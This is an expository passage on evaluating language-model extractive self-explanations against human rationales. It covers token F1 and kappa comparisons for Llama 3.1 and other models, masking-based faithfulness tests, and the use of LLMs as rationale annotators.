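
Overlap with annotations can also be used to judge the words that a language model quotes to support its answer. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's quotations with the selections of a small hard model, FR trained with an attacker. These are the token F1 scores on beer reviews, out of 100:

| | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
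| Llama, two examples in the prompt | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on labels | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 |
| Hard model, about 10% selected | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |
| Hard model, about 20% selected | 82.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 |
| Hard model, about 30% selected | 74.6 | 55.1 | 44.2 |

The length of the selection accounts for much of the variation. If people mark a share $g$ of the text and the model selects a share $s$, the highest possible token F1 is

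$$\frac{2\min(s,g)}{s+g}$$

Annotators marked 18.5% of the words for look, so the best possible score is about 70 when a model selects 10% of the words, 96 at 20%, and 76 at 30%. The hard model's 74.6 in the last row is close to the maximum of 76, so it found nearly all the marked words and lost points mainly because it had to select too many others.

Llama's quotations had no set length. Its precision and recall after fine-tuning imply that it quoted roughly 9–11% of each review, so the 10% row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the hard model is ahead of fine-tuned Llama by 7 points on smell and 12 on palate, and slightly behind on look. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored low partly because it misunderstood the task. In one case it had to explain a rating of the beer's look and quoted praise for its taste, including "nice bitter dry aftertaste". It had less of this trouble on hotel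 reviews, where it scored between 41.1 and 51.6 with two examples in the prompt.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) is a broader study that now covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model labeled film reviews and news articles and, if the label was right, marked the evidence for it. Brandl and Eberle use κ instead of F1 because F1 rises with the share of selected words and does not correct for chance.

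| Task | κ between models and people |
|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles, signs of forced labor | 0.12–0.48 |
| Evidence for and against climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

In the news articles, agreement was higher for signs with obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime, than for the abuse of vulnerable people. The climate results are low, but the three human annotators also agreed little with each other (average κ of 0.36). All the figures exclude texts that the model labeled wrongly, where a user most needs a good explanation.

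Brandl and Eberle also masked the marked words in the film reviews and news articles and measured how much the models' preference for the right answer fell. Masking the models' own selections had at least as much effect as masking the human ones. When only the first few words were masked, it also had more effect than masking those chosen by gradient × input or layer-wise relevance propagation. The post-hoc scores were often highest for formatting, such as the special token that opens the text, and for names of news agencies.

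This is encouraging for self-explanations, but the comparison favored them. A list of marked words has no order, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the masking order that lowered the output fastest, whereas they kept each post-hoc method's own order. When they masked the models' words in random order instead, the effect was weaker. The models also marked the words only after giving the label, so these are not hard rationales.

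Language models have begun to replace the human annotators too. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used language models to mark the important words in two datasets that had no rationales, after testing several models and prompts on a dataset with human annotations. On 30 hand-marked examples per dataset, the chosen prompt reached a token F1 of 0.88 for ungrammatical sentences but only 0.66 for film reviews. Its precision on the reviews was 0.58, so people had not marked 42% of the words it chose. A method that scores well against such annotations may agree with another language model more than with people.
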